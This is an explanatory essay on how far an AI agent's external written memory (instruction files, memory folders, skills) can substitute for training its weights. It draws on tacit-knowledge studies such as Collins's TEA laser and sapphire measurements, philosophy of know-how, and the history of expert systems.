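# How far external written memory can substitute for weight updates in AI agents

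## Two places an agent can keep what it learns

External written memory is text and code that an AI agent keeps outside its language model and reads back in later sessions. An agent can also keep what it learns in the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to any input. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) observes that widely used agents keep their experience in external stores by default, and that lasting changes to the weights from an agent's own work remain uncommon. Researchers disagree about how much training such a store can replace.

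### Models, context windows and harnesses

A large language model takes in text and predicts what should follow, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, usually many billions of numbers, come from training on very large collections of text and then on instructions and tasks. Developers then release the model and mostly leave the weights alone. Such a model is called frozen, and its weights are the same after ten thousand conversations as they were at release.

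A frozen model must get anything it did not learn in training through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, any standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and the contents of files the model has opened. Models often do a task better when the window also contains instructions or worked examples for it, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model that sees three invoices sorted by a firm's house rule may be able to sort a fourth the same way. The improvement lasts only while the instructions or examples stay in the window.

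An agent cannot rely on loading all of its written memory into the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the model relates every token to every other, giving n² pairs for n tokens, and that recall becomes less accurate as the window fills.

The same page defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The harness is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and loads the files. Writing for the agent-software company LangChain, Chase (2026) uses Anthropic's coding agent in *Continual learning for AI agents* to distinguish three parts: Claude is the model, Claude Code is the harness, and the user's own instruction and skill files are the context that configures it. Changing any of the three can improve the agent.

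### How an agent learns by writing

Suppose a company lets an agent answer questions about its sales database. Cancelled orders stay in the orders table, and only a status code of 9 sets them apart from real sales. The agent might learn this as follows.

1. Act. A manager asks for March revenue. The agent adds up every row in the table and reports 1.3 million euros.
2. Receive feedback. The manager replies that the finance department has 1.2 million. The agent goes through the rows and finds that the cancelled orders account for the gap.
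3. Write. The agent composes a note: "Status 9 in the orders table means cancelled. Leave these rows out of revenue. Checked against the finance figure for March."
4. Store. The harness saves the note to a file. The session ends and the context window empties.
5. Retrieve. Weeks later a colleague asks for revenue by region. The harness loads the file, or the agent searches its notes for "revenue".
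6. Read. The note enters the context window beside the new request.
7. Act again. The agent's query leaves out status 9, and the total is right the first time.

None of these steps changes the model. Between storing and reading, the lesson exists only as a few words on a disk. The process can fail at any step, since the agent may draw the wrong lesson, fail to write it down or fail to find it again. The agent also has to guess, in part, what is worth remembering, because it doesn't yet know what comes next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this difficulty as central to memory design.

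Many systems therefore also maintain their stored memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading. One way to manage memory is consolidation, in which a model reviews stored notes and logs between sessions to correct, merge and reorganise them. Anthropic calls this "dreaming".

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that Anthropic's definition of memory covers what Claude learns from experience and keeps across sessions. The definition excludes weight changes, in-context learning within one conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation so that it can continue in a fresh window.

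### The forms of written memory in 2026

Instruction files are the simplest form of written memory. People write most of them, in plain text, to record what they would otherwise have to explain again, such as the commands that build a program, a team's naming conventions, and rules the agent should always follow. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. It can instead read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents also use.

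The agent itself writes the files in a memory folder. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a folder named /memories, and the developer's software carries out the commands. The model has a standing instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to record its progress because its context window could reset at any moment. In the documentation's worked example, a customer-service agent lists the folder's contents, finds a file of service guidelines and another of refund policies, and opens the guidelines before drafting a reply.

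The harness determines how much of a folder reaches the model. Claude Code keeps an index file, MEMORY.md, with separate topic files beside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens topic files only when it needs them. If the note about cancelled orders is on line 40 of the index, the model has it from the start, but if it is on line 240, the model starts work without it, even though the note is still on disk. The harness supplies notes as context, so the model may not follow a note even if it has loaded.

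Skill files hold procedures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a main instruction document, supporting resources and the conditions under which the skill applies. The resources may be text, such as templates and reference pages, or code that the agent can run. Collections of these files, called skill libraries, have become large. One public platform, SkillsMP, has more than 700,000 skills, according to the survey.

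Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how a harness can make many skills available without filling the context window. At the start, the model sees only each skill's name and description. If a skill looks relevant, the model opens its full instruction file, then any further files it needs. A skill for PDF forms includes a script that extracts all of a PDF's fields, and the agent can run it without loading the script or the PDF into the window.

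Raw logs, which Chase calls traces, are complete records of what an agent did. They are too long to reread in full, so they serve mainly as material for a model to extract notes from or for developers to train on. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can remain after the record of the session that produced it is gone. Some stores also add a layer above the notes. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's experiments posted on the Korean PyTorch forum, lists a wiki of linked topic pages alongside the logs, the selected notes and the short text that loads at the start.

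### How training changes the weights

To put the lesson about cancelled orders into the weights, developers begin with examples rather than a note. They might collect several hundred questions about revenue, each paired with a correct database query that leaves out status 9. For each question, the training program has the model compute how probable it finds the correct query, token by token. A loss function turns the result into a single number, which is high when the model gives the right tokens a low probability. The program then calculates, for every weight it may change, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

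θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The program repeats this over many batches of examples. Afterwards the developers try the model on questions that were not in the training set and, if it does well, put it in place of the old one. The new model leaves out cancelled orders with no note in its window. Nobody can point to the line where the rule stands, because the training has spread it over a great many small changes.

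Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which developers can attach and remove. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter adds two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total.

In reinforcement learning, the training signal comes from scores, so no one has to supply example answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a test or a judge scores them. The update then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. It can change the full set of weights or an adapter.

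This kind of training is rarely based on a single user's corrections. Chase notes that companies mostly train one model for the whole agent, although in theory they could train an adapter for each user. He also says that losing old abilities during new training is one of the central difficulties.

### The two routes in symbols

Xu and colleagues describe a model's output X as following a probability distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and C is the content of the context window. Anything that changes an agent's output therefore has to change θ, as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do, or C, as prompts, retrieved notes and skill files do.

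The written store is distinct from C, however. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, uses M for the whole store and m for the part that the agent retrieves at a given step. Only m enters the window, along with the instructions and whatever the agent is observing. An agent that learns only by writing can therefore enlarge M for years while its weights at time t still equal its initial weights (θₜ = θ₀). A new note can affect what the agent does only when retrieval brings it into C.

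Some arrangements are borderline. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classifies adapters as "external parametric memory" because they attach to a frozen base model. Xu and colleagues instead count a persistent adapter as part of θ. Their choice is more useful for comparing notes with training, because an adapter comes from training and its contents are numbers that no one can read as a note. A stored script belongs with notes. It may run entirely outside the window, but its results reach the model through C, and the weights don't change. The same is true of changes to the harness.

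### What it would mean for notes to replace training

Written memory substitutes for a weight update on a given task if the frozen model with its notes does as well as a trained model would without them. This definition leaves open which occasions count, and three tests use different ones.

In the return test, the agent repeats a task with new inputs, such as working out August revenue after working out March revenue. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory is blank at the start of every task, on accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. This comparison matters because a capable model may rediscover what is in its notes every time, in which case the notes save effort but add no ability.

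The transfer test uses a held-out task, which is similar to the tasks the agent learned from but new to it. For example, the marketing department might want a count of active subscribers from a subscriptions table that also keeps cancelled entries, under a different code. The note about status 9 does not cover that code. The agent passes if it has learned the broader habit of checking for rows that should be excluded before it counts anything. A better note might supply that habit, and a model trained only on revenue queries might lack it, so an agent could pass or fail with either written notes or weight updates.

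The removal test measures how an agent performs without its memory file. A frozen model's weights never change (θₜ = θ₀), so with no note in the window it performs as it did on the first day. Xu and colleagues build much of their case on this result, and they reserve the term "internalized memory" for a lasting change in the model itself. But the result is true by definition, and its practical importance depends on how often an agent will have to work without its file. An employee who needs a manual is no worse at the job while the manual is on the desk. Xu and colleagues also grant that external stores are often preferable for information that changes or that someone may need to delete.

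All three tests assume that a person or a model can put the lesson into words or code. Research on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words, examines what is lost at that step, for example when laboratories tried to build a laser from published papers.

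## What laboratories could not learn from published papers

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge. To study it, a researcher needs a task that only some people can do, even though all of them can read the same papers. Harry Collins, then a sociologist at the University of Bath, found such a task in the building of a new laser. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he visited laboratories and asked how each had learned to make the laser work.

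### The TEA laser

A gas laser needs an even electric discharge. Raising the gas pressure should give more power, but above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. In early 1970, when no other laboratory had got past about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls Origin announced a carbon dioxide laser running at full atmospheric pressure. Its builders used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent the discharge across the axis of the beam instead of along it. This design is called a TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric".

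The equipment needed to copy the laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. It was also obvious whether a copy worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

In the summer of 1971, some months before anyone sold TEA lasers, Collins located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built one or were building one. He found them by asking at each laboratory who else was working on the laser. That method could easily miss a group that had no contacts and worked from papers alone, which is the case that matters most here. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks found three, four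 and one of the seven laboratories, respectively, and no new ones. But if the checks work independently, and an isolated group is as easy to find as the others, all three would still miss it about one time in five. Collins interviewed members of all seven laboratories at length, and later did the same at five laboratories in Canada and the United States that had helped to pass the technique to Britain.

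Most British scientists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A fuller article followed in a physics journal in June, and about thirteen papers a quarter were soon citing it. Yet Collins writes that "no-one to whom I have spoken" had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports. Several had tried and failed. He does not claim that nobody ever could, since a group might reinvent the laser without reading anything. But he goes further than this evidence when he concludes that skills do not pass from one person to another through writing.

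The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so through contact with one that already had it working. Collins maps twelve main transfers of information. Four involved a person who moved for a long period, for example as a visiting fellow or a student on placement, and the others took place through visits and telephone calls. Groups often still failed after a visit and had to visit or telephone again. The contact also had to be with someone who had built the laser. Collins twice heard of people who tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built it, and they got nowhere.

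Part of the trouble was that the builders did not know what made their own lasers work. One had four theories of the device, which contradicted each other. A spokesman at Origin recalled noticing that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. (Inductance is the tendency of a circuit to resist sudden changes in current.) Collins tells a similar story in the Physics Today interview. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode so long, and its inductance so high, that the laser did not work. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how far apart the parts are.

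Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory passed on the shape of its electrodes as a set of equations, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group tried and failed to machine electrodes that precisely, and Collins estimates that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had built one with electrodes made from lengths of aluminium banister rail.

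But scientists also withheld some information deliberately. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove the achievement, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. This weakens the case as evidence about tacit knowledge, because readers of a deliberately incomplete paper will fail to repeat the work even if its writers could have put everything into words. In 1974 Collins thought the early articles were priority claims and little else, but in 2021 he described the information in the journals as very good.

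A fairer test was under way when Collins wrote, though he did not yet know its outcome. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from a recent article in an instruments journal, which gave scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making the tool that shaped the electrodes. The laboratory's members began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, they decided to have the electrodes made from graphite instead of aluminium.

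### The Q of sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case. Physicists in Moscow had been reporting a measurement for about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat it, in 1999. Secrecy matters less here because the experimenters had described their method in a book and received visitors.

The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly it stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. If it vibrates f times a second, then

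Q = πfτ

where τ is the time in which the vibration shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q, because such mirrors add less noise to the signal. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, and none got above about 5 × 10⁷. For a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, the Russian figure means that τ is about 53 minutes. The best Western figure means about seven.

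To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread and clamps the ends of the thread above it. The experimenter then pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air. Any leak lowers the measured Q, so mistakes mostly produce low readings. A laboratory that got a low value could not easily tell whether the fault lay in its technique, its piece of sapphire or the Russian claim.

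In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he believed was good. The Glasgow group tested it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions and never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. They kept trying because a week of working with Checkhov had persuaded them that he knew what he was doing. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week and measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West. They then got a similar result from sapphire grown in America.

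Collins interviewed the Glasgow group and watched some of its runs. He records what its members had been doing before and what they saw Checkhov do.

| Choice | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the air | About two and a half hours before each run | About half that, keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement |
| Length of the suspension | Similar to that planned for full-size detectors | As short as possible |
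| Suspension material | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk thread |
| Grease | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from human skin |
| When to believe a value | When several runs in a morning agreed | After days of tiny adjustments |

Each of these lessons can be stated in one sentence once somebody has noticed it. The Russians had published two of them. Their book, available in English since 1985, contains a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rough sketch. They had also written that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal.

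The published papers did not specify how much grease to use when hanging a crystal from a silk thread, and the right amount proved hard to describe. Checkhov rubbed lard on a thick thread, wiped most of it off, and briefly hung the crystal in it. This left a thin ring of grease on the crystal where the fine silk thread could then sit. His other method was to run the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. After one disappointing run, a Glasgow experimenter judged from the look of the ring that there had not been quite enough grease, but he had no unit for the right amount. The Glasgow group also found that some people's skin was too dry to supply the grease, and began recording in its notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

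The group's leader said that patience was the main thing they had learned. Collins thinks that papers could convey some of this too. Experimenters could report how many months and runs the first success took, and how many a practised team still needs. With a few such lines, readers would know whether a week of failure means that something is wrong or only that they should carry on.

The visits do not show how much tacit knowledge mattered on its own, because Checkhov also brought thread, crystals and a reason to persevere. It was also possible to get the result without a visit. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated the Russian measurement independently, using tungsten wire.

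### When people stop practising

If part of a skill exists only in the people who practise it, the skill can be lost even when every document about it survives. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make this argument about nuclear weapons design, a field with very extensive records. They grant that textbook physics would outlast almost anything, but argue that design also depends on judgement that designers acquire by working with older designers. If design work stopped and the last designers died without successors, a state that wanted the weapons again would have the documents, but its task would be closer to "reinvention rather than simply copying".

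*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about research based on history and interviews, points out that Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an early American design and set out to copy it. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told the researchers emphatically that large computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired.

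The Soviet delay is hard to interpret because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the country also had to build up an industry after a devastating war. Their British example also complicates the argument, because moving people did not make copying quick. Several British scientists had worked on the American project, and Britain still took longer than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi say the knowledge would be lost only in a qualified sense, because people could work it out again. They also found nothing to rule out a quicker route to a cruder result.

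The value of a document depends on its reader. The programs and reports at the weapons laboratories were useful to people who already had the judgement to apply them. Likewise, how much a short note can convey to an AI agent depends on what the model that loads it already knows.

### Why later groups needed less help

Collins chose the TEA laser partly because it was new, which he says probably made it unusually suitable for his argument. Nobody knows at first which details of a new technology matter, but the need for help shrinks over time. Even early on, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its expertise, and the American group with the detailed article began with a telephone call. After the 1999 success, a member of the Glasgow team repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, though they had watched Checkhov at work. Builders also began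 to pool what they knew. The design in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (Maggs, 1976) came from an attempt to combine everything people had learned about TEA lasers by 1974.

A laboratory could also buy the laser. Two Canadian firms bought patent rights to versions of it, and one was soon selling the device with some success. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build one. A buyer needs to know how to operate the laser, but can leave the leads and electrodes to the manufacturer. The manufacturers still need the skill to build it, and the two firms received engineers' drawings and continuing advice from the inventors, but far fewer people need that skill. Similarly, a stored script, such as the one for PDF forms, can let an AI agent do a task without knowing how to write the script.

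When a laboratory fails to copy a device from a paper, it may still be possible to write down the missing knowledge. Anyone can now write the instruction "keep the lead between the capacitor and the top electrode short", which would have saved the early laser builders a great deal of trouble. Scholars disagree about how much tacit knowledge can never be written down, but in the laser's case a large and decisive piece of it fits in one sentence.

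What an agent can usefully write down still depends on when it writes. The instruction about the lead is easy to write because people later worked out why some lasers failed. An agent writes its note soon after the event, when it may understand its success no better than the first builders understood theirs, and it will record what it believes mattered. A full log might contain a detail that the note omits, just as a photograph of a working laser would have shown the short lead to someone who knew to look for it.

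### Replication in psychology

After many well-known findings in experimental psychology failed to reproduce in the early 2010s, reformers tried to write everything down by publishing their materials, data and analysis code and registering their plans in advance. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) examined how much difference this had made. They followed 16 replication studies that Dutch funders had paid for, interviewed the 16 leaders and about 20 other researchers, and observed the work in six of the studies.

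Most of the replicators expected to follow a recipe. One said there was no room for creativity because everything had to go by the book, but later found that "every time I read it, I read something different." Many had to consult the original authors. One researcher praised the detail in the paper she was replicating, but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Even new protocols, written so that other laboratories could follow them, needed explaining. In a large joint replication, the manager of one laboratory arranged a video call with the protocol's writers to go through it.

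These gaps differ from the one about grease because the original authors closed them with words, in messages and conversations. A longer document could have contained the answers if its writers had foreseen the questions. Training people to run the experiments also required practice. In a study of stress, a research assistant had to learn to be strict and cold towards the participants. She copied her supervisor and practised, and the supervisor also had trainees go through the procedure as participants so that they knew how it felt. An assistant learning to use an eye tracker was advised to practise on a roommate and "get a feeling for it".

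Brenninkmeijer and colleagues conclude that Collins's picture still holds in this respect. But they chose the passages most relevant to his work, so their agreement is less independent than a fresh analysis would have been. They also describe how assistants learned, but did not test whether an assistant with only a good manual would have obtained different data.

Psychologists have no physical sign that they have copied an experiment correctly. If a team finds no effect, it may have lacked some skill, or the original result may have been due to chance. Several teams tried to prevent arguments about this by deciding in advance what would count as success. One team was replicating a study in which 98 per cent of participants reportedly behaved as predicted. It debated whether to require 50 or 75 per cent, and chose 75 partly because it thought reviewers would prefer that.

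## Kinds of tacit knowledge and which of them an AI agent faces

How far written memory can go depends partly on why a piece of knowledge is unwritten. The early laser papers did not mention the short electrical lead because nobody knew that it mattered, and an agent could easily write a note about it. The sapphire papers did not specify the right amount of grease because nobody had a unit for it, and it is less clear what an agent could write about that.

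Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a million others, usually without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's later work, points out that the claim is ambiguous. It could mean that people can't put everything they know into words at any one time, or that some of what they know can never be put into words.

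Polanyi also discussed riding a bicycle, and here he could state the principle. A rider who is travelling at speed v and tipping over by an angle α must steer towards that side, in a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist who doubles their speed needs a curve four times as wide to balance the same tilt. No one balances by working this out, and a beginner who learns the formula will still fall off. But a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by it. The formula is a complete description, though people can't use it as an instruction. By contrast, developers never wrote down how to recognise faces. They trained the software's weights on photographs, and it now recognises faces very well.

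### Why a rule is not enough

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that skill cannot consist of knowing rules. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can then recite them all on demand but may still play stupidly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it. An agent with a folder of notes can fail in the same ways, by not opening the right file or by opening it and misusing it.

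Adding another rule that says how to apply the first doesn't help, as Ryle shows by adapting a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. Suppose an agent accepts that an order is cancelled (p) and has a note saying that if an order is cancelled, it should be left out of revenue (p → q), but fails to conclude that it should leave this order out (q). Its developers add a second note: if p is true, and p → q is true, then q is true. The agent accepts that too. It now has three statements instead of two, but it still lacks the ability to infer q from them. A third note wouldn't help either. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) makes the same point with an instruction manual, which is written for a reader who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one.

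An agent that learns from text must have some ability to apply text that did not come from its notes. In a frozen model, the weights supply that ability. Notes therefore cannot replace training altogether, but this does not limit how much a capable reader can gain from them. Ryle says it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person succeeds, and he accepts that novices can start by memorizing a logician's formula.

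The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject Ryle's distinction and hold that knowing how to do something is a case of knowing a fact. In their definition, quoted in Bzdak's *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (2008), Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way of riding, she knows that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of this fact "under a practical mode of presentation". Their reply to the regress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is that people often use facts without deliberately considering them, as a driver does when braking at a red light. If using a fact need not be deliberate, it need not require further know-how, so the regress never starts.

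The phrase about a practical mode is a problem for Stanley and Williamson. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The learner believes it and so knows a fact about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson have to say that the learner does not know the fact in the practical way. Critics suspect that this "practical way" is just the skill under another name. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that one can grasp a fact properly or improperly, so the question of skill returns. The dispute matters less for written memory, because on either view the instructor's sentence did not teach the learner to swim.

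Carlotta Pavese's proposal, described in the same encyclopedia's *Knowledge How*, is more useful here. She models the practical way of knowing on a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular system can carry out. By this standard, a text can be practical for one reader and not for another. The note about status 9 works because the model can already write a database query and add a condition to it. "Apply the right amount of grease" does not break the task into steps a newcomer can carry out.

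### Collins's classifications

In the sapphire paper, Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact. Two details from the laser case fit this list well, although Collins does not refer to the laser in it.

| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | What the first laser articles held back from rivals |
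| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask | Checkhov's use of a poorer vacuum for trial runs |
| Ostensive | Pointing, demonstrating or touching can convey it, but words, diagrams and photographs cannot | How a good ring of grease looks |
| Unrecognised | The expert does not realise that it matters, and the learner simply picks up the habit | The laser's short lead, before people thought about inductance |
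| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how they do it | Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language |

Unrecognised knowledge often becomes recognised as a science matures. Scholars disagree about whether the last kind can be explained. Some expect physics and chemistry to one day explain everything people can do, including speech. Others think language is a social achievement that no study of individual brains could explain.

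In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) later reclassified tacit knowledge into three types, based on how hard each is to put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten because people keep secrets from each other or don't realise what others need to be told. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it tacit "for no deep reason" and says people can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this type.

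Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Collins thinks science can in principle explain it, even if the explanation does not help the rider.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals only share in it. The same cyclist needs it to ride in traffic. Language is another example, because its speakers together determine what counts as correct and keep changing it. Collins says nobody can put this type into words "as far as we can foresee", though he does not rule out that some genius will.

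Most skills involve more than one type. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. All three types also feel alike to someone who lacks the knowledge, because the remedy for each is to spend time with a person who has it. A failed attempt to copy something therefore doesn't show which type was missing.

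*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks instead of knowledge. He has written that balancing on a bicycle is "not quite so tacit after all" because a robot might do it by formula, but that wouldn't change what a human cyclist knows. The article also questions whether the laser's short lead was ever knowledge, since the builders who copied it had no idea that its length mattered. This is a fair criticism of Collins as a theorist of knowledge, but his attention to tasks is useful for deciding what an agent should store, because a laser with a copied short lead works whether or not anyone knows why.

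### When writing it down does not pay

Some economists doubt that so much knowledge is impossible to write down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) separate knowledge that somebody has already put into words, knowledge that somebody could put into words but has not, and knowledge that nobody can. They set the last group aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second, where people decide whether to write something down based on the costs and benefits they expect. Kimble gives a detailed account of their argument in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*.

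Cowan and colleagues also think that researchers have been too quick to see tacit knowledge. A group may know its "codebook", an agreed set of terms and rules for interpreting its documents, so well that no one ever opens it. A visitor who sees no codebook in use may wrongly conclude that none exists. In their view, many well-known studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake.

If an expert needs 40 hours to write a manual that saves each newcomer two hours, it takes 20 newcomers to recover the time spent on it. A laboratory that takes on one student a year would be sensible not to write it. An agent can write a note in seconds, so one later use may be enough. If Cowan and colleagues are right about the economic reasons practice goes unrecorded, agents should record much more of it than people do. But keeping the record up to date still takes work. Kimble notes that each new entry both adds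 to a codebook and draws on what is already there, so somebody has to keep the whole consistent.

Their critics have two main complaints. The first, which Kimble takes from Paul Duguid, is that a codebook needs a reader who can interpret it, and if another codebook has to explain it, the result is a regress much like Ryle's. The second is that organisations tend to write down the wrong things. An early project at Xerox recorded how the company thought its employees should work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later proved vital. By 2007 Balconi, Pozzali and Viale, in *The “codification debate” revisited*, thought the argument had reached an impasse. But Collins agrees that relational knowledge can be written down, and Cowan and colleagues leave the rest out of their analysis, so the disagreement is largely about how much of each kind there is.

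### Expert systems

Expert systems were an early attempt to make computers use written expertise. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules, which a separate program, the inference engine, applied to each new case. Stanford's MYCIN used roughly 500 rules to identify the bacteria causing serious infections and recommend antibiotics. In one blind comparison, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford doctors, but hospitals never adopted it for routine care. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to check and complete orders for its computers, was a commercial success.

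Most later projects did less well. Specialists found it hard to say what they did, and the rules they gave often failed on the next unusual case. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the work at Stanford, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Upkeep was also expensive. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to keep revising them as the company's products changed. Like Ryle's weak chess player, an inference engine could not judge when a rule was out of place. It applied any rule whose conditions matched, even where any doctor would have seen that something was odd about the case.

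A language model with notes avoids much of this. It can interpret a loosely worded note and often detect when the note doesn't fit the situation. It can also write notes from its own attempts, without interviewing anyone. So the failure of expert systems is weak evidence against written memory in general, though it is good evidence that large collections of rules are hard to maintain.

### An agent's notes beside a laboratory's papers

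Collins drew up his categories for people. Applying them to agents is analysis, not an experimental result, but it helps to show which obstacles agents also face.

An agent that writes for its own later sessions has no rival to keep secrets from and no journal editor cutting its text. So concealment should matter little for such an agent, though it made the laser case unreliable as evidence.

Mismatched salience should matter less too, because the writer and the reader are often the same model. Kimble recounts Polanyi's example of a traveller who describes a journey in a letter to a friend at home, who draws on different knowledge to read it. A model reading its own note has the same general knowledge and habits of phrasing as the writer, but it lacks the context of the session in which the note was written. At the end of a long session, "use the corrected table" is clear to an agent that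 has the whole session in its context window. A week later, the same model may find three corrected tables and not know which one the note means. The advantage also shrinks when a company switches to a new model and keeps the old notes.

The biggest difference is in what the reader already knows. A model's training data contain many examples of practices that no one set out to describe. Programmers seldom explain how they choose a variable name or where they look first for a bug, but millions of their files and discussions show them doing it. Grammar is the clearest case. Collins used it as his example of knowledge that people cannot state, and it is among the things language models do best. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that these models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the internal structure that causes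 a system's behaviour. This partly reverses the usual order of difficulty. A model can write a fluent report, which takes knowledge nobody can fully state, without knowing a fact that could be written in one line, such as that status 9 means cancelled.

Agents can also store working code, which is more like shipping the laser than publishing the paper on how to build it. Collins calls an experiment packaged this way "turnkey". A saved script can preserve details whose importance nobody has recognised. Suppose a script pauses for two seconds between requests because its author copied that line from elsewhere, and the pause happens to keep a server from refusing them. Every later run benefits, although no note mentions the pause. If someone removes it to save time, the script fails, with no record of why.

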